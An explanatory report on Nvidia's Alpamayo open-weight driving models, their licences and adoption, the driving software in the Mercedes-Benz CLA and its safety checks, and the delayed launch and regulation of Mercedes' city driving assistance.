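A carmaker could use Alpamayo to label recordings or train a student model without disclosing it, and buyers couldn't tell from the finished car. Nvidia would benefit in either case if the student ran on its hardware. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that Nvidia gives the models away and sells the computers that developers optimise the distilled versions for.

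## How open is Alpamayo, and who uses it?

Companies and researchers can download the Alpamayo models, change them and use them in commercial products. They cannot train the same models from scratch, because Nvidia keeps the original training data private. Many researchers work with Alpamayo, but the evidence that carmakers build products with it is much weaker.

### What Nvidia has released

The licences in this table come from Nvidia's fact page and describe the situation in August 2026.

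| Item | Available to outsiders? | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super | Yes | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Code for running the models | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and labelling | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| AlpaSim and AlpaGym | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Main driving dataset and reconstructed scenes | Yes, with restrictions | Nvidia's own dataset licences |
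| Software for reading the main dataset | Yes | MIT |
| Original training data (80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, about 115,000 for 2 Super) | No | None |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are common open-source licences that let anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the original notices. Developers must log in to Hugging Face and accept the terms to download the weights.

This is enough to run the models and adapt them to other cameras or traffic rules. Tracing a mistake to its source is much harder without the training data. A developer who suspects a recurring error in the labels can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, but can't search the 3 million original traces for the faulty ones, fix them and retrain the model.

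Outsiders also can't determine whether reasoning improves a model of Alpamayo's full size. The fairest test would be to train a second 10-billion-parameter model on the same recordings without the reasoning traces, but only Nvidia has those recordings.

### From a research release to a commercial licence

Nvidia first released Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use, so a carmaker could experiment with it but not build a product from it. Nvidia promised in the January press release that future models would come with "options for commercial usage".

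On 28 May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, published OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models that Nvidia later chose for Alpamayo. The foundation also announced that Nvidia would use the licence for four of its model families, but Alpamayo was not yet one of them.

On 4 August, Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super under OpenMDW-1.1 and extended the licence to the older Alpamayo models. Nvidia's software catalogue now describes *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) as "ready for commercial use". Some older model cards still had non-commercial wording in August, but Nvidia says the new licence replaces it.

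The OpenMDW-1.1 licence is free and lets anyone use the models for any purpose, change them, and give away or sell the result. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets. Companies do not have to publish their changes.

The licence has two conditions. Anyone who passes on a model, or part of one, has to include the licence and the original notices. Anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, loses the right to use it.

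If a carmaker patents a path-planning method and sues a competitor, claiming that Alpamayo uses it, the carmaker loses its own right to use Alpamayo, even though it did not sue Nvidia. It keeps that right only if it was responding to a lawsuit from the competitor.

Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but it applies only to patents. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation says in the application for OpenMDW's approval as an open source licence that adding copyright claims was the only substantive change from the previous version, and that corporate legal teams suggested it (Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*).

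The licence does not restrict what developers do with a model's outputs, so a carmaker can distil Alpamayo by training a compact network on its outputs, then sell cars with that network. The carmaker probably does not have to mention Alpamayo, because the network contains no part of the original model. Dolan points out that some providers of commercial models try to restrict such uses of outputs.

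Nvidia provides the models without warranty and excludes liability for damage, so the licence gives the carmaker no claim against Nvidia if a car with a distilled model crashes. The carmaker is also responsible for checking whether others have rights in the model, for example because their copyrighted material was in the training data. This is hard to check when the data is private.

### Whether Alpamayo is open source

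Nvidia called Alpamayo a family of "Open-Source AI Models" in the title of the January press release. By August, its fact page listed "Alpamayo is open source" among common wrong answers about the product.

The fact page is right, at least by the usual standard. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the most widely used definition of open source and decides which licences meet it. It has approved Apache 2.0, so Alpamayo's code is open source. Dolan submitted OpenMDW-1.1 for review in August, and the OSI had not yet decided when Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reported on the application.

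Approval of OpenMDW would not settle whether Alpamayo is open. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that the licence defines what people may do with the material a publisher releases, but not what the publisher has to release. Nvidia could therefore use an approved licence for the weights and still keep the training data private. Open Source For You reports disagreement over whether a model without public training data should count as open. "Open weights" is the more accurate description of Alpamayo.

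### Stricter terms for the driving data

The licence for Nvidia's main driving dataset is much more restrictive than the one for the models. Nvidia can revoke it at any time. It expires 12 months after the first download, and users must then destroy all their copies. They may not share any of the data.

The dataset may be used only to develop self-driving and driver-assistance systems "using NVIDIA technology". The licence does not define this phrase, so it is unclear whether a company meets the condition if it trains its model on Nvidia processors but puts another maker's chip in the car. Nvidia's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, the page for a converted part of the dataset, confirms that commercial use is allowed within these limits.

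The licence also requires users to keep confidential information secret, which it defines to include "any results of benchmarking" relating to the dataset. Taken literally, this could stop a university from publishing how well its model performs on the data. Nvidia evidently doesn't intend that, since it recommends the dataset for research and runs public competitions with the same kind of data. But a cautious legal department might still ask for written permission.

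Some of the restrictions protect the people in the recordings. Users may not identify faces, track number plates or use the data to enforce traffic laws. These rules would be hard to enforce if anyone could copy and redistribute the videos. Privacy is therefore a good reason for at least some of the strictness, but it does not explain the requirement to use Nvidia technology.

Half of the clips come from the United States and half from the European Union, so developers elsewhere need their own recordings of local roads.

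### KE:SAI's criticism

KE:SAI, which published its own small driving model in November 2026, criticised Nvidia for releasing only Alpamayo 1's weights and the code to run it, not the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe. KE:SAI argued that such gaps make it harder for other researchers to fix a model's weaknesses. It also suspects that Nvidia selected the 80,000 hours from more than a million, in which case the selection method may be an important part of the recipe too.

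The criticism is correct about the data, but it omits the parts of the training recipe that Nvidia has made public. In March, Nvidia announced scripts for fine-tuning Alpamayo 1 and training it further with reinforcement learning. Around the beginning of June, it gathered scripts like these in a collection called Alpamayo Recipes. AlpaGym and the labelling program are also public.

These tools all help developers adapt a finished model or prepare data for it. They do not cover the first stage of training, in which Alpamayo learned to drive from tens of thousands of hours of recordings. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes that stage, but other researchers would need the code and data to reproduce it.

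Nvidia would find it hard in practice to release everything. Its public dataset holds about 1,700 hours of driving and takes up 133 terabytes. At the same rate, 80,000 hours would take up about 6,300 terabytes, more than most university groups could store. The training code would be much easier to publish, and researchers could try it on the smaller public dataset.

KE:SAI did roughly this with its own model, releasing the code, the weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. The training needs so little computing power that other groups can change one step and see what happens.

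However, more than 90% of KE:SAI's training data comes from Nvidia's public dataset. This data enabled a small group to build a model that beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, but repeating KE:SAI's "fully open" training requires data that Nvidia can withdraw.

A company that wants a driving product can start from Alpamayo's weights and may never need the original recordings, but a researcher who wants to know which part of the training made the model good or bad at something needs much more than Nvidia has released.

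### Why a chip company gives its models away

Nvidia presents openness mainly as a benefit to developers. In the August announcement, it argues that they can build on Alpamayo without training every basic skill from scratch, while keeping control of their own data and the specialised models they develop. Briski (2026) similarly argues in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that European organisations can adapt Nvidia's open models with local data and run them on "infrastructure they control".

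They still need to buy that infrastructure, and Nvidia sells it. A carmaker that wants to distil Alpamayo into a small model for its cars first needs data-centre processors to run Alpamayo as the teacher. Alpamayo 1.5 takes about 0.7 seconds per plan on a workstation card. Producing one plan for every second of 10,000 hours of recordings would take about 300 days on a single card, or three days on a hundred cards.

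Alpamayo 2 Super is more demanding. According to its model card, Nvidia has so far tested it only on the H100, one of its expensive data-centre processors. The carmaker also needs processors to train the student model and test it in simulation.

Nvidia's larger business could be in the cars, because it intends the distilled models to run on its DRIVE AGX Thor computer. A carmaker downloads Alpamayo once but needs a computer for every car that uses the system. Nvidia also offers a car operating system, a safety system called Halos, a standard set of sensors and computers called DRIVE Hyperion, and help putting the software into production.

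Nvidia's January press release quotes Owen Chen, an analyst at S&P Global, who says that openness will speed up innovation across the industry. But Nvidia chose the quotation, which does not address the company's commercial motives.

The model licence does not require anyone to buy from Nvidia, and a carmaker may distil Alpamayo into a model for another company's chip. The models run on PyTorch, an AI framework that also supports other makers' processors. But the carmaker would have to do more of the engineering itself, because Nvidia has optimised its tools for its own hardware. Except in the dataset licence, Nvidia relies more on convenience than on legal restrictions to keep customers.

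Openness brings Nvidia other benefits. Nvidia says that feedback from users helped shape the additions it announced in mid-2026. When researchers find a weakness in Alpamayo or a way to make it faster, Nvidia can use the results in its next model. Developers who test their software in AlpaSim also become familiar with Nvidia's tools and metrics before they choose a supplier.

The release is just as useful whatever Nvidia's motives. A start-up that could never afford to collect 80,000 hours of driving data gets a capable model for free, even if Nvidia hopes to sell that start-up computers later.

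### What the download figures mean

Nvidia's most prominent evidence of adoption is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. EV Magazine's *Autonomous Driving & Physical AI* reported 100,000 for Alpamayo 1, which made it Hugging Face's most downloaded robotics model at the time. Nvidia reported more than 400,000 for all Alpamayo models around the beginning of June, more than 500,000 on 4 August and more than 600,000 later that month. Most of these must be of the two older models, because the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super came out only on 4 August.

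The download numbers reflect a lot of interest, but they don't measure how many people use the models. A developer who installs Alpamayo on ten computers may download it ten times, and an automated test may download it every time it runs. Someone else may download it once, try an example and never return. Marco Pavone, Nvidia's director of autonomous vehicle research, has warned against treating downloads or experiments as confirmed use in production.

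### Use by researchers

Research papers are better evidence because they show what people did with the models. Outside groups have tested Alpamayo's reasoning and driving, measured its speed and made smaller or faster versions of it.

Some of this research is critical of Alpamayo. The KAIST researchers changed the model's traces, ran it again, and showed that the traces have only a weak influence on its path. They could not have done this with a model that ran only inside a company's cars. Making such tests possible may be the most important benefit of the open weights for safety research.

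Outsiders have also trained the model on other companies' data. *Alpamayo R1 + Waymo Fine-tuning* describes three versions of Alpamayo 1, each trained on about 800 real or synthetic clips based on Waymo's recordings, together with clips from Nvidia. Alpamayo uses images from a telephoto camera, which Waymo's data lacks, so the developers substituted the centre of the front camera's image. Even this modest experiment used eight Nvidia H200 processors for training.

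### Use by companies

The four organisations that Nvidia named in January were only "showing interest" in Alpamayo, and the companies' own statements are no stronger than that.

Lucid's Kai Stepper praised simulators, datasets and reasoning models in general, without mentioning Alpamayo. JLR's Thomas Müller welcomed Nvidia's decision to publish the models but did not say that JLR would use them. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia said Alpamayo "creates exciting new opportunities for the industry". Only Wei Zhan of Berkeley DeepDrive, an academic group, described a plan to use Alpamayo, saying the release would let the group train "at unprecedented scale".

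The evidence about Uber is now firmer. Its researchers tested Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator, which shows that the company has at least evaluated them, but not that it plans to use Alpamayo in a robotaxi.

On its fact page in August, Nvidia still listed only the same four organisations and stressed that interest is not the same as production use. It also warned against confusing these four with the many more companies that use its DRIVE hardware, such as General Motors, Toyota and Volvo. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast had chosen DRIVE Hyperion, but Nvidia said it was a mistake to call them Alpamayo customers.

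The licence does not require companies to disclose that they use Alpamayo, so more may be using it than have said so.

Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, but did not name a carmaker on its fact page. A named car with such a model would be much stronger evidence of use than download counts, especially if the carmaker confirmed what Alpamayo had contributed.

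### Robots and off-road vehicles

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it was extending Alpamayo 2 Edge beyond ordinary cars to industrial vehicles, humanoid robots, four-legged robots and other mobile robots. It named farming, construction, mining and logistics as possible uses.

Two days later, Nvidia (2026) introduced a 2-billion-parameter version for robots. It receives camera images and a written instruction, and predicts the positions and directions that will take the robot to its goal. A separate controller moves the robot's legs or wheels. Nvidia also published a recipe for adapting the model to a humanoid robot, which it tested in simulated rooms.

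Another recipe, for off-road vehicles, uses a small network called a router that learns how to combine the original driving model with a version trained on rough ground. This reduced off-road path error by 13% and recovered some of the accuracy on normal roads.

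## What software drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA?

Outside China, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs DRIVE AV, which combines a neural network that plans the driving with conventional software that checks the plan. The car almost certainly does not run any of the published Alpamayo models. The large ones are far too slow for its computer, and the smallest came out only in November 2026. Nvidia may have used an Alpamayo model to train the network in the car, but neither company has confirmed this.

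### Does the CLA run Alpamayo?

Many news reports from January 2026 described Alpamayo as part of the CLA's software. TechSpot wrote that it would debut in the car later that year, and TechInformed described it as one of two driving systems that run in parallel. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), "Mercedes Benz with Alpamayo" would be on the road in the first quarter. Rocket Drew of The Information wrote more cautiously of "tech based on Alpamayo".

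The reporters' accounts matched what Huang said. According to the Rev transcript, he explained when the car uses each of its two systems by saying that if it is confident, "I'm going to have Alpamayo do it". Only Nvidia's press release and its post about the CLA distinguished Alpamayo from DRIVE AV.

Nvidia's later statements are no clearer. In April 2026, Nvidia's product page for DRIVE AV presented Alpamayo separately, as a family of models and tools for developing Level 4 vehicles. By August, Nvidia had added to the page that Alpamayo "is deployed on the E2E stack", meaning the end-to-end part of DRIVE AV. That month, its fact page still described the Alpamayo models as teacher models that stay in the data centre. The product page covers Level 2++ to Level 4, so the added sentence may refer to future driverless cars rather than the CLA.

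In October, Nvidia was also using the name Alpamayo for its driving software. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Volvo Cars and the ride-hailing company Bolt had chosen the "Alpamayo Stack". Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* describes this as driving software that carmakers can combine with Nvidia's standard sensors and computers. A carmaker could therefore truthfully say its car uses Alpamayo even if the car runs none of the published models.

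The CLA's hardware is better evidence of which software it runs than the product names are. The car has an Orin chip, from the generation before Thor, and the larger Alpamayo models are too slow to drive in traffic even on Thor. Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run in a car, but Nvidia optimised it for Thor. Nvidia also released it months after journalists had ridden through San Francisco in CLAs with working city software.

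The CLA could still use a network distilled from Alpamayo. Ksenia Se, who interviewed Ali Kani of Nvidia during a ride in the CLA, lists distillation from a large teacher into a small in-car model as one direction in which the software is developing. Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027, which is also when Mercedes-Benz planned to introduce city driving in the US, but Nvidia did not name the CLA. If that forecast was right, the CLAs that customers were already driving in August did not have such a network.

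There is also no evidence that the CLA writes reasoning traces. Se says a driver could in principle ask an Alpamayo model "Why did you stop?", but the current CLA system is not designed for this. We can therefore infer little about how the CLA drives from experiments on Alpamayo's reasoning, or about whether reasoning works from a smooth ride in a CLA.

### Two driving systems in parallel

The neural network in DRIVE AV works much like Alpamayo but doesn't write out reasons. According to Se, it converts sensor data into tokens and uses them, along with directions from the navigation system, to produce a trajectory. It learned to drive from recordings of human drivers.

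The network does not learn while the car is on the road. heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* explains that the test cars record critical situations, such as when the driver has to intervene. People analyse the recordings, and Nvidia simulates many variations of each incident to improve the software. Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever* says that the car itself uses Nvidia's Omniverse simulator in real time to match a strange sight with something familiar. This is probably a misunderstanding, because Nvidia describes Omniverse as a tool for testing software before it goes into the car.

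The second part, which Nvidia calls the classical safety stack, has an older, modular design. It detects road users and signs, estimates collision risk and applies explicit rules. Engineers can trace why it rejected a manoeuvre, which is very hard to do with a large neural network.

Accounts differ on how the neural network and the classical stack share control. Huang said both systems run all the time, and a "policy and safety evaluator" decides whether the neural network can handle the situation with confidence. If not, the classical stack drives. In heise online's account, the neural network proposes what to do and the classical stack checks each proposal. In Se's example of such a check, the network might see a gap in traffic and plan to turn right at a red light, and the classical stack would block the turn because a sign prohibits it.

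These accounts are compatible because the car could use the classical stack both to veto a single manoeuvre and to take over for longer. They leave out how confident the network has to be, how often the classical stack takes over, and what happens if control changes halfway through a turn.

The business news site Quartz reports that the system runs ten quick predictions of what will happen next and acts when eight of them agree on a safe move. This may explain how the car measures confidence. Agreement is a reasonable sign of confidence, but all ten predictions can contain the same mistake because they come from one network.

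### What the safety stack can and cannot catch

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the neural network plans to continue at 10 metres per second. If the classical stack detects the pedestrian, it can calculate that the two paths cross, reject the plan and brake. It can do this without diagnosing the network's mistake.

The protection is weaker if both systems fail for the same reason. For example, if the network missed one pedestrian in 10,000, the classical stack missed one in 1,000, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million cases. But they depend on the same cameras and radars, so glare or heavy rain can affect both systems. If the classical stack missed one in ten of the pedestrians that the network missed, both would miss one pedestrian in 100,000, a hundred times as many.

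The classical stack also needs a rule that fits the situation, and rules vary by country. For example, the American all-way stop at a dead traffic light would be wrong in Germany, where some traffic lights are off at night and priority signs apply instead, as La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz adapted the software to such differences. Even with the right rule, the classical stack can stop the car at a dead traffic light but may be unable to tell whether another driver is waving it through.

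Many driving mistakes break no rule. Se lists hesitation, excessive politeness and clumsy lane changes among the system's remaining weaknesses. A safety check can stop a car from entering a gap that is too small, but it can't easily make an overly cautious car enter one that is large enough. A stricter check can add to the problem, because each false alarm may make the car brake unnecessarily. Se noticed a little of this "ghost braking" during the ride.

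### Halos and the safety certificates

Nvidia says it built the classical stack on Halos. In public, "Halos" usually means Nvidia's whole safety programme, which covers chips, software, development tools, testing and help with certification. Se reports that in the interview it also meant just the classical stack in the car. A statement that a car "has Halos" therefore does not show which checks run while it drives.

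Huang said in the keynote that "every line of code" in the system was safety certified. The certificates and assessments that Nvidia lists in a post about the CLA are narrower:

- The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's processes for protecting its chips, platforms and software against hackers.
- Nvidia's operating system for cars, DriveOS 6.0, meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, the standard for dangerous faults in vehicle electronics.
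- TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

These checks are worthwhile, but none shows that the neural network makes good decisions in traffic. On its DRIVE AV product page, Nvidia calls only the classical part "safety-certified".

### The sensors and the computer

The CLA has ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Two of the cameras face forward, one with a wide-angle lens and the other with a telephoto. According to heise online, four more give a view all round the car, and another four detect crossing traffic and vehicles in the blind spots. Radar measures the distance and speed of other vehicles, including in the dark, and the ultrasonic sensors detect objects very close to the car.

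These add up to 27, the number on Mercedes-Benz's current product page, *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*. The "some 30 sensors" in January reports came from a Mercedes-Benz text that listed the same 27 sensors but rounded up the total, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026).

The difference in computing power is more significant. The January text listed up to 508 trillion operations per second (TOPS), while the product page, updated in November, lists up to 254. One Orin chip provides 254 TOPS, so 508 is the figure for two, and Huang spoke of "dual Orins" on stage.

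The car probably uses one Orin chip. A Quartz report on a ride with Kani refers to the "single Orin chip the car currently uses", and heise online and RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) both give 254 TOPS for the cars in San Francisco. Mercedes-Benz has not explained the change. It may have planned a version with two chips, or its January text may have been wrong.

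A second chip could also have served as a backup, but at Level 2 the driver is the backup, so a carmaker can save the cost of one. Kani told Quartz that Level 4 will need more computing power and extra sensors, including lidar. Hyperion 10, Nvidia's standard design for Level 4 cars, gives an idea of the difference.

| | Mercedes-Benz CLA | Hyperion 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior cameras | 10 | 14 |
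| Radar sensors | 5 | 9 |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 12 | 12 |
| Lidar | None | 1 |
| Driving computer | One Orin | Two Thors |

A software update therefore can't make a CLA meet Nvidia's design for Level 4. Dickmann (2026), an engineering consultant who used to work at Mercedes-Benz, considers lidar unnecessary for Level 2 if the cameras and radars are good enough.

### Cooperative steering

In many driver-assistance systems, a driver who wants to correct the steering has to push against the motor that turns the wheel. The system may then switch off until the driver turns it on again. In the CLA, the driver can adjust the steering while the system stays on. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System* reports that this takes no more effort than normal steering.

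The driver can make small steering corrections without switching the system off. If the car is about to pass a cyclist with a metre to spare and the driver would prefer a metre and a half, the driver can turn the wheel slightly, and the car moves over and continues along the route. Dickmann reports that pressing the accelerator does not automatically switch the system off either, so the driver could use it to get the car moving when it waits too long at a junction.

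The feature should make drivers more willing to correct small mistakes, but it could also make it less obvious who is in control. A conventional system usually switches off noticeably, whereas a driver who has just made a large correction in the CLA might be wrong about whether the system is still on. The driver is legally responsible whether the system is on or off.

Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel even with cooperative steering. J.D. Power describes MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO as "a purely hands-on system" that uses a touch-sensitive steering wheel and switches off if the driver lets go. The drivers in Huang's video and the Quartz ride kept their hands off the wheel, but these were company demonstrations and do not show what owners are allowed to do. During Dickmann's ride in Germany, the test driver had to hold the wheel in a prescribed way, and the car monitored where the driver was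 looking.

### Is this the first car with Nvidia's full driving software?

Nvidia supplies the CLA's driving software as well as hardware. Carmakers such as Volvo and Toyota already used its chips or other driving hardware. Nvidia's team told Quartz that the company built the CLA's driving, parking and active safety functions with help from Mercedes-Benz, and that both companies must approve the software before customers get it.

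Mercedes-Benz claims more of the credit, calling itself "the architect" of its assistance systems. It also developed MB.OS, the car's operating system. Huang's phrase "entire stack" therefore reasonably describes the driving system, but not all the software in the car.

In January 2026, customers could use only some of these functions. Edmunds describes three levels of equipment for the American CLA:

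| Equipment | Functions |
|---|---|
| Standard | Adaptive cruise control, help with staying in the lane, blind-spot monitoring |
| MB.DRIVE ASSIST | Also keeps the car centred in its lane and changes lanes on request |
| MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO | Also follows a route through the city, including turns, stop signs and traffic lights |

Every CLA has the same cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, so Mercedes-Benz can add functions through software. The third level cost $3,950 with three years of service, $2,000 more than the second, but its city function was not yet available. In November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* that hands-free motorway driving had arrived and that city streets would follow in 2027.

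The CLA was thus the first car for which Nvidia developed the full range of driving software, but its first buyers did not get the part that Huang demonstrated on stage. At CES, Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius called that part "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research.

### The Euro NCAP award

Buyers already had the active safety functions, which warn the driver or intervene to prevent a crash. These functions helped the CLA win an award from Euro NCAP, the European organisation that tests the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP named it the best performer of 2025 for achieving the year's highest overall score.

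Euro NCAP scores cars in four categories. Nvidia considers two of them most relevant to its software: the protection of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and "Safety Assist". Both include functions that help avoid crashes, for example automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance. The overall score also reflects how well the car protects people in a crash, which has little to do with Nvidia's software.

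Only standard equipment counts towards the award, so the optional city driving system could not have contributed. The award is good evidence that the CLA is safe and that its emergency functions work, but not that it can drive itself across San Francisco. Huang's description of the CLA as "the world's safest car" is too strong, because Euro NCAP compared only the 49 models it tested that year.

### Different software in China

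Chinese customers can also buy a CLA with MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, but its driving software comes from Momenta, a Chinese company in which Mercedes-Benz has invested since 2017. heise online attributes the choice of different partners to regulation and politics. Mercedes-Benz told Dickmann that both versions should behave the same way, apart from adjustments for local signs, road markings and traffic customs.

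Similar behaviour would be convenient for drivers, but it wouldn't make the two systems equally safe. They may make different mistakes, so results from China are not evidence about Nvidia's software. Mercedes-Benz says on its product page that it will be the first carmaker to offer such a system in the US, Germany and China. That claim refers to a product name and a set of functions, and it counts the work of two software suppliers together. Mercedes-Benz has since chosen a third supplier, the British company Wayve, for another model.

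### The partnership since 2020

Around 2018, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz collaborated on MBUX, the carmaker's infotainment system, which uses Nvidia processors, according to Digital Engineering 24/7. They later agreed to develop driving software together.

In June 2020, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia announced a common computing system for future Mercedes-Benz cars, based on Nvidia's next generation of driving hardware. Källenius said in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA to Build Software-Defined Computing Architecture for Automated Driving* (2020) that customers would be able to download new capabilities and upgrades. The companies planned to introduce the system from 2024. The CLA, the first car with MB.OS, came about a year later, and its city driving function came after that.

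On 16 October 2026, the companies extended their partnership to more highly automated cars, including Level 4. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) lists MB.OS, Hyperion, Alpamayo and Halos as parts of the plan. The companies therefore officially plan to use Alpamayo in future Mercedes-Benz cars, whatever its role in the current CLA.

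## When does the city driving system reach customers, and how well does it drive?

At the beginning of December 2026, the city driving function of MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO was not available to customers outside China. Mercedes-Benz planned to give it to selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich that month, and to launch it in the US and Germany in the first half of 2027. Journalists who have tried the system mostly praise its driving, but their trips were short and hosted by the companies behind it. There appear to be no public figures on how often it crashes or needs the driver's help.

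### Promised dates

The launch moved back during the year, and Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz were never as optimistic in writing as Huang was on stage.

| Date of the statement | Who made it | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Huang, in the keynote | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Nvidia, in its blog post | By the end of 2026 | No date |
| January 2026 | Mercedes-Benz | Later in 2026 | No date |
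| May 2026 | Mercedes-Benz | Later in 2026 | Selected German cities by the end of 2026, all of Germany from early 2027 |
| October and November 2026 | Mercedes-Benz | Selected owners in California from December 2026, general launch in spring 2027 | Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich from December 2026, German launch in the first half of 2027 |

Huang gave his US date just after showing a video of a CLA driving itself through San Francisco, but customers will get that function about a year after that date. The date was right only if he meant the car itself, which was on sale in the US by May at the latest.

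Nvidia's written date was more realistic. If the Californian programme starts on time, the software will be on some US roads by the end of 2026. Mercedes-Benz had planned a much wider launch. The trade magazine WardsAuto reported that the company had confirmed the system would launch across the US in 2026, in both the CLA and the S-Class.

Mercedes also scaled back its plan for Germany. In May, Mercedes-Benz's *Point-to-point navigation* (2026) promised the system in selected cities by the end of the year, and Reuters' *Mercedes targets year-end Germany rollout for urban assisted driving* gave early 2027 for the rest of the country. By October, the first stage had been reduced to an early-access programme. Hesse's *Mercedes-Benz bringt Point-to-Point-Fahrassistenz nach Deutschland* (2026) reported that only selected existing customers whose cars have the right equipment will receive the software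 update.

The system has been on sale in China since late 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Mercedes Unveils Partial Self-Driving on City Streets*. Huang later said he expected Asia to get it last. The Chinese version uses Momenta's driving software, so its launch does not count towards Nvidia's promise.

### What American CLA buyers could use

Press reports often implied that the city system was already available. In January, CleanTechnica wrote that Mercedes-Benz "has launched" it in the US. In May, CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* described a "limited" US version for $1,950. In October, La Rocco wrote of a German launch following those in China and North America.

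The "limited version" that CBT News described was almost certainly MB.DRIVE ASSIST, an ordinary driver-assistance package that cannot turn at a junction or stop for a red light. It cost $1,950, which is $2,000 less than the full $3,950 package and matches the price in the May report. The functions CBT News lists also match, as they include help with steering, lane changes and parking.

Hands-Free Highway Assist, Mercedes-Benz's function for hands-free motorway driving, is separate from the city system. It was "now available" in the US according to the headline of Rivers' November article, but the text gives a date of early 2027. On approved motorways, drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The car can also change lanes to overtake or reach an exit.

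American CLA owners could therefore use the following:

| Period | On motorways | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Early to late 2026 | Adaptive cruise control as standard; lane centring and lane changes on request as an option | No address-to-address driving |
| From December 2026 (planned) | Hands-free driving for selected owners in California | Address-to-address driving for selected owners in California |
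| From spring 2027 (planned) | Hands-free driving on approved roads | Address-to-address driving in all cars with the required hardware |

The early-access programme is open to the electric CLA and GLC, the S-Class, and the GLE and GLS SUVs, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The carmaker will choose participants from people who own or lease one of these models.

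### Prices

A customer who paid $3,950 in January for three years of the full package would go without the city function for more than a year of that period, unless the three years start when Mercedes-Benz turns the function on.

It is uncertain whether this price still applies. In November, Hogan's *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* reported that the company had not announced a US launch price for the system. German prices have not been announced yet either.

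Current owners whose cars have the required hardware can buy the function and receive it through an over-the-air update, DeMattia explains in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The CLA has the sensors as standard, but some electric GLCs lack necessary parts, according to Hogan.

### Why the launch took longer

Neither company appears to have publicly explained why the American launch slipped into 2027. The most direct comment is from an Edmunds reviewer, who wrote early in the year that Mercedes-Benz was taking its time to make sure the system worked properly.

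Regulation probably doesn't explain the delay in the US. Carmakers there certify their own cars, and no federal agency has to approve a Level 2 system before customers use it. Mercedes-Benz could have released the software as soon as it was satisfied with it, so the delay is probably due to unfinished development or testing, or to a commercial decision.

Mercedes-Benz also had a recent reason to be careful. Bierenkoven reports that it came to "regret" rushing Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system it had previously sold that let drivers look away from the road under certain conditions. In the US, Drive Pilot worked only in parts of California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. Level 3 also required state-by-state certification, according to WardsAuto, and Mercedes-Benz avoids this requirement by keeping the driver responsible.

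In Germany, regulation is a much better explanation. The UN rules that Mercedes-Benz relies on for a wider European launch were not due to take effect until January 2027, so an ordinary launch under them was never realistic by Huang's date of mid-2026.

### Rules in the US and Europe

American regulators mostly act after a system is on the road. Carmakers have to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order a recall.

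In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can offer the system to customers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for "driver control assistance systems", which are all SAE Level 2.

To get approval, the manufacturer submits a representative car and documents describing how the system works and where its limits are. The approval authority or a testing organisation then audits the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After launch, the manufacturer must keep monitoring how the system performs.

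The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop. According to the regulation, these checks cannot directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else.

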